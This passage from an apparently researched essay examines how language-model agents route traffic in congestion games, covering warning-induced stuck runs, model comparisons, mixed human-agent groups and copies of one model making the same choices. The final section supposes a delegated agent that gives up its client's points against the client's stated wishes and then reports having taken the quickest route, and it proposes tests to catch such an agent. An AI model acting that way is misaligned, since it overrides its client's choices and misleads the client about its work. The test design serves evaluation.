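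These results may not carry over to a Braess network, because contributing to a common account can be in a person's own interest. In the 2022 game, someone who pays in 20 units keeps the other 20 if the group succeeds. Someone who pays nothing has a one-in-ten chance of keeping 40 if the group fails, worth four units on average. A driver who takes the shortcut faces no such risk. Programming an agent to avoid the shortcut commits the client, but it does not change anyone else's route unless the others can see the commitment and make their own choices depend on it.

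### One warning, one crowded road

An agent trying to save its client time may still avoid the faster road. The clearest demonstration is a game that Ezaki and colleagues ran with 50 copies of gpt-5.4-mini. The game has two identical roads and is not a Braess network. A trip takes 20 minutes plus 80 minutes times the share of drivers on the chosen road, so an even split gives everyone 60 minutes. That split is both the equilibrium and the social optimum, and no driver has to choose between its own time and the group's.

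These agents' trips averaged 96 minutes with no traffic report and 71 with a report of the previous day's travel times. When the researchers gave them a tip naming the road with less traffic the day before, the average fell to 64 minutes, not far above the 60.8 expected if agents chose by coin toss. The average rose to 95 minutes when the researchers added a sentence to the tip warning that many drivers were expected to see it and switch, so the named road might become congested.

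The warning led agents to expect that the others would move to the quiet road, so nearly all of them stayed where they were. The road remained quiet, and the next day's tip named it again with the same warning. The typical split was close to 47 drivers on one road and three on the other, at which a trip takes 95 minutes on the busy road and 25 on the quiet one. All ten runs got stuck this way, and none had recovered when the researchers extended them from 60 rounds to 100.

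The agents did not correct the mistake with experience. In matching runs with 20 agents, they changed roads after only 3% of slow trips. The few that tried the quiet road and had a fast trip almost always went back to the crowded one the next day. Adding the previous day's travel times to the warning reduced the average only to 86 minutes.

The wording had some effect. A stronger warning raised the average to nearly 100 minutes, while one of two paraphrases gave 83. The prompt also asked agents in every condition to consider how other drivers might react, and Ezaki and colleagues acknowledge that this may have encouraged this kind of anticipation.

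Altruism can't explain why the agents stayed on the crowded road. With a 47 to 3 split, an agent that moved to the quiet road would have had a 26-minute trip, saving itself 69 minutes and the other drivers a combined 69. In a Braess network, the same reasoning, "everyone will take that road, so I'll stay off it", would usually save the others time, so an observer could easily mistake it for generosity.

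### Other models and more reasoning

Ezaki and colleagues repeated the comparison with other models and with different reasoning settings, which control how much a model works through a problem before answering. The table gives average travel times in minutes over five runs. The last column shows how many runs got stuck. The researchers counted a run as stuck if the split was very uneven, agents switched little and the same road stayed busier for at least ten rounds.

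| Model and setting | Tip | Tip and warning | Stuck, tip / with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, no reasoning | 65.2 | 94.0 | 0 / 5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, low reasoning | 66.9 | 70.0 | 0 / 0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, medium reasoning | 62.3 | 74.7 | 0 / 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna, no reasoning | 67.8 | 78.4 | 0 / 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna, medium reasoning | 92.4 | 89.5 | 5 / 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.3 | 88.0 | 0 / 0 |
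| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78.1 | 83.3 | 0 / 0 |

The warning made travel slower in every row except that of GPT-6 Luna, a newer OpenAI model, with medium reasoning. At that setting, which is Luna's default, the tip alone kept almost every agent off the quiet road. Luna seems to have taken other drivers' reactions into account without the warning. In one run, 88% of its stated reasons under the tip alone mentioned other drivers switching or crowding, compared with 61% for GPT-5.4-mini.

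Reasoning helped one model stop getting stuck but caused another to get stuck, so an experimenter can't assume that a newer model, or one that reasons for longer, will have better reasons for avoiding a road. Claude and Gemini never met the full definition of being stuck, but they were already slow without the warning because only about a quarter of their agents followed the tip.

### Why copies make the same mistake

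People given the same warning had much shorter trips than the GPT agents. Ezaki and colleagues recruited 240 people for 12 groups of 20 and paid each person a bonus for short trips. The groups averaged 62.0 minutes with a report of the previous day's times and 61.8 with the tip and warning, both about what they would get by choosing routes with coin tosses. Groups of 20 GPT agents averaged 73 minutes with the report and 96 with the tip and warning. The human instructions did not ask people to anticipate others' reactions, so the comparison isn't exact.

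The human groups stayed balanced because some people habitually followed the tip and others habitually avoided it, so their errors roughly cancelled out. The people were not all reasoning better than the agents. Under the warning, 98 of 100 agents followed the tip less than a tenth of the time, compared with 11 of 120 people.

Giving agents different messages can have a similar effect. In a group of 20 agents, the average trip took 65 minutes when five received a warning and the other 15 received only the previous day's travel times. This was shorter than when none or all of them were warned. The travel times drew most agents to the quieter road, the warning kept others off it, and the two mistakes partly offset each other.

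In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) measured how similar models' answers are in a task that didn't involve roads. They asked 16 language models and 301 people to name a city, a colour, a letter and nine other things. One group only had to answer, a second was rewarded for matching a partner's answer, and a third was rewarded for giving a different one. The table shows how often two answers matched.

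| Aim | Two people | Two copies of one model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any valid answer | 14% | 58% | 37% |
| Same answer | 31% | 72% | 53% |
| Different answer | 4% | 27% | 9% |

Copies of a model are better than people at choosing the same answer as each other, but much worse at choosing different ones. GPT-4o, the model in the 18-driver experiment, gave the same answer as its copy 39% of the time when trying to give a different one. The models' written reasoning often included the right strategy of choosing something obscure, but copies tended to choose the same obscure thing.

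Simple remedies helped only partly. Raising the temperature reduced matches slightly, but the change was not statistically significant. Models given personas based on the human participants still did much worse than people. Asking a model to list many answers and then pick one at random reduced matches between copies to 12%, so the models could do better than they did by default.

A Braess network involves both tasks, since drivers must match to take the shortcut together and differ to share the outer routes. Ballestero and colleagues' percentages don't apply directly, because they studied words and because even coin tosses match half the time when there are only two routes. But the pattern fits the GPT-4o drivers, who could nearly all settle on the shortcut but crowded onto one road when they needed to split.

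More capable models may not solve the problem. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, groups of three or four agents overloaded a shared resource in 72.5% of rounds with larger models and 53.8% with smaller ones. Both did worse than random requests, which would have overloaded it about 26% of the time in one set-up and 31% in another. The runs differed in more than model size, so they are only weak evidence that larger models do worse than smaller ones.

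### People among the agents

Ezaki and colleagues then put people and agents on the same two roads. Another 240 people played in 24 groups, each with 20 players including the agents. Eight groups had 5 GPT agents, eight had 10 and eight had 15. Everyone received the tip and warning. The people knew that some players were AI but not how many. The agents' prompt did not mention people.

| Agents and people | Agents' average trip | People's average trip | Whole group |
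|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 15 | 61.2 min | 61.3 min | 61.3 min |
| 10 and 10 | 66.5 min | 57.2 min | 61.9 min |
| 15 and 5 | 80.2 min | 43.5 min | 71.0 min |

The agents kept avoiding the road named in the tip, and the people learned to take it. With 15 agents present, the people followed the tip 62% of the time in the first few rounds and 95% in the last ten. They did this without an accurate idea of how many players were agents. On average, people guessed 63% in groups where a quarter of the players were agents and 69% in groups where three-quarters were.

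With 15 agents and five people, the group average was 71 minutes, much lower than the 96 for agents alone. The five people could hardly have lowered it further. If they all take one road and all 15 agents take the other, the people's trips last 40 minutes and the agents' last 80, for an average of 70. All the extra travel time from the imbalance fell on the agents. With ten of each, the group average was within two minutes of the ideal, but the averages for people and agents still differed by nine minutes.

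In all eight sets of groups, the split became less even as the number of agents rose. If the sets were independent, the probability of a result this extreme by chance would be 1 in 256, but the researchers recruited several of the sets in the same sessions. No agent in the experiment had a client, but Ezaki and colleagues point out that if clients bore their agents' costs, a better group average could hide a disadvantage for those who delegate.

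People may not give way in return when agents give way to them. Earlier experiments found that people cooperate less with machines than with one another. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (2026) reports that people cooperated with language-model agents as much as with other people when the agents acted fairly, but not when they acted selfishly or altruistically.

### Who pays when 15 of 18 avoid the shortcut

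Suppose that 15 of the 18 drivers in the Braess network are agents that avoid the shortcut, and the other three are people who take it. The numbers of drivers on O-L and R-D add up to 21 however the agents split between the other two routes, because each agent uses one of these roads and each person uses both. Each person therefore loses 210 points. The losses of the agents' clients depend on the split.

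| Agents on O-L-D and O-R-D | Clients on O-L-D | Clients on O-R-D | People on the shortcut | Average of all 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 7 | 320 | 310 | 210 | 297.8 |
| 12 and 3 | 360 | 270 | 210 | 320 |
| 15 and 0 | 390 | – | 210 | 360 |

The first row is the social optimum. Every client loses less than the 360 points each driver loses in the selfish equilibrium, but at least 100 points more than the three people on the shortcut. If all 18 drivers took turns using the three places on the shortcut, each would lose an average of 297.8 points. If the same three people take it every day, the clients lose an average of 315, which is 17.2 more than if everyone took turns.

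In the last row, the agents all make the same choice. The average is 360, the same as if all 18 had taken the shortcut, so the average alone would hide both the avoidance of the shortcut and the 180-point gap between clients and people.

On the two identical roads, people who adapted to the agents eased the agents' congestion by moving to the empty road. On the Braess network, people who adapted would slow the agents down by taking the shortcut. If all 18 drivers avoid the shortcut and split evenly, each loses 300 points. If three people then switch to the shortcut, they each lose 90 points less, and the agents' clients lose about 15 more on average. People in the laboratory learned to take this shortcut when they played one another, so they would probably also take it among agents that left it empty.

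This arrangement is also fragile. In the first row, any client could save 90 or 100 points by telling their agent to take the shortcut, or by driving themselves. If the experimenter shows clients what the other drivers lose, many may switch, and as more do, costs move back towards 360 for everyone. Delegated agents will keep avoiding the shortcut only if their clients don't know how much they could save by switching, don't mind, or have bound themselves to the arrangement.

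### Testing delegated drivers

The two-road results suggest a way to check why agents avoid the shortcut in a Braess network. The experimenter can run the same game with and without a sentence warning that many drivers are expected to take the shortcut. A selfish agent that compares the costs should ignore the warning, because the shortcut is dominant. An agent that mistakes a busy route for a slow one will avoid the shortcut more often when warned. An altruist may do the same, because it expects to slow more people by joining them. To tell these two apart, the experimenter also needs to test the warning in the no-harm version, where avoiding the shortcut helps nobody.

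Copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes, so 18 agents avoiding the shortcut in one game may reflect a single mistake made 18 times. This is another reason to count each game as one observation. Running some games with several models would show whether only one model avoids the shortcut. If agents have to split between the outer routes, the program can assign each agent a route or draw one at random, so that a failure to split doesn't obscure the choice about the shortcut.

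Measuring an agent's loyalty to its client requires a separate test with a client in the prompt. In the first version, the client has asked for the shortest trip and the other 17 drivers have committed to the shortcut, so a loyal agent takes the shortcut too. In the second, the traffic is the same, but the client is willing to lose up to 50 points if the others gain more than that in total. Avoiding the shortcut loses the client 30 points and saves the others 170, so the agent should avoid it. In the third, all 18 clients have signed an agreement to avoid the shortcut, and the other 17 agents are keeping to their assigned outer routes, nine on O-R-D and eight on O-L-D. The agent could save its client 110 points by breaking the agreement, but it should take O-L-D as promised.

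An agent that avoids the shortcut in all three versions isn't following its client's wishes, and one that always takes it is treating every client as selfish. The experimenter should also ask the agent to report back to the client after the trip. If an agent in the first version gives up 30 of its client's points and then says it took the quickest route, it has misled the client.
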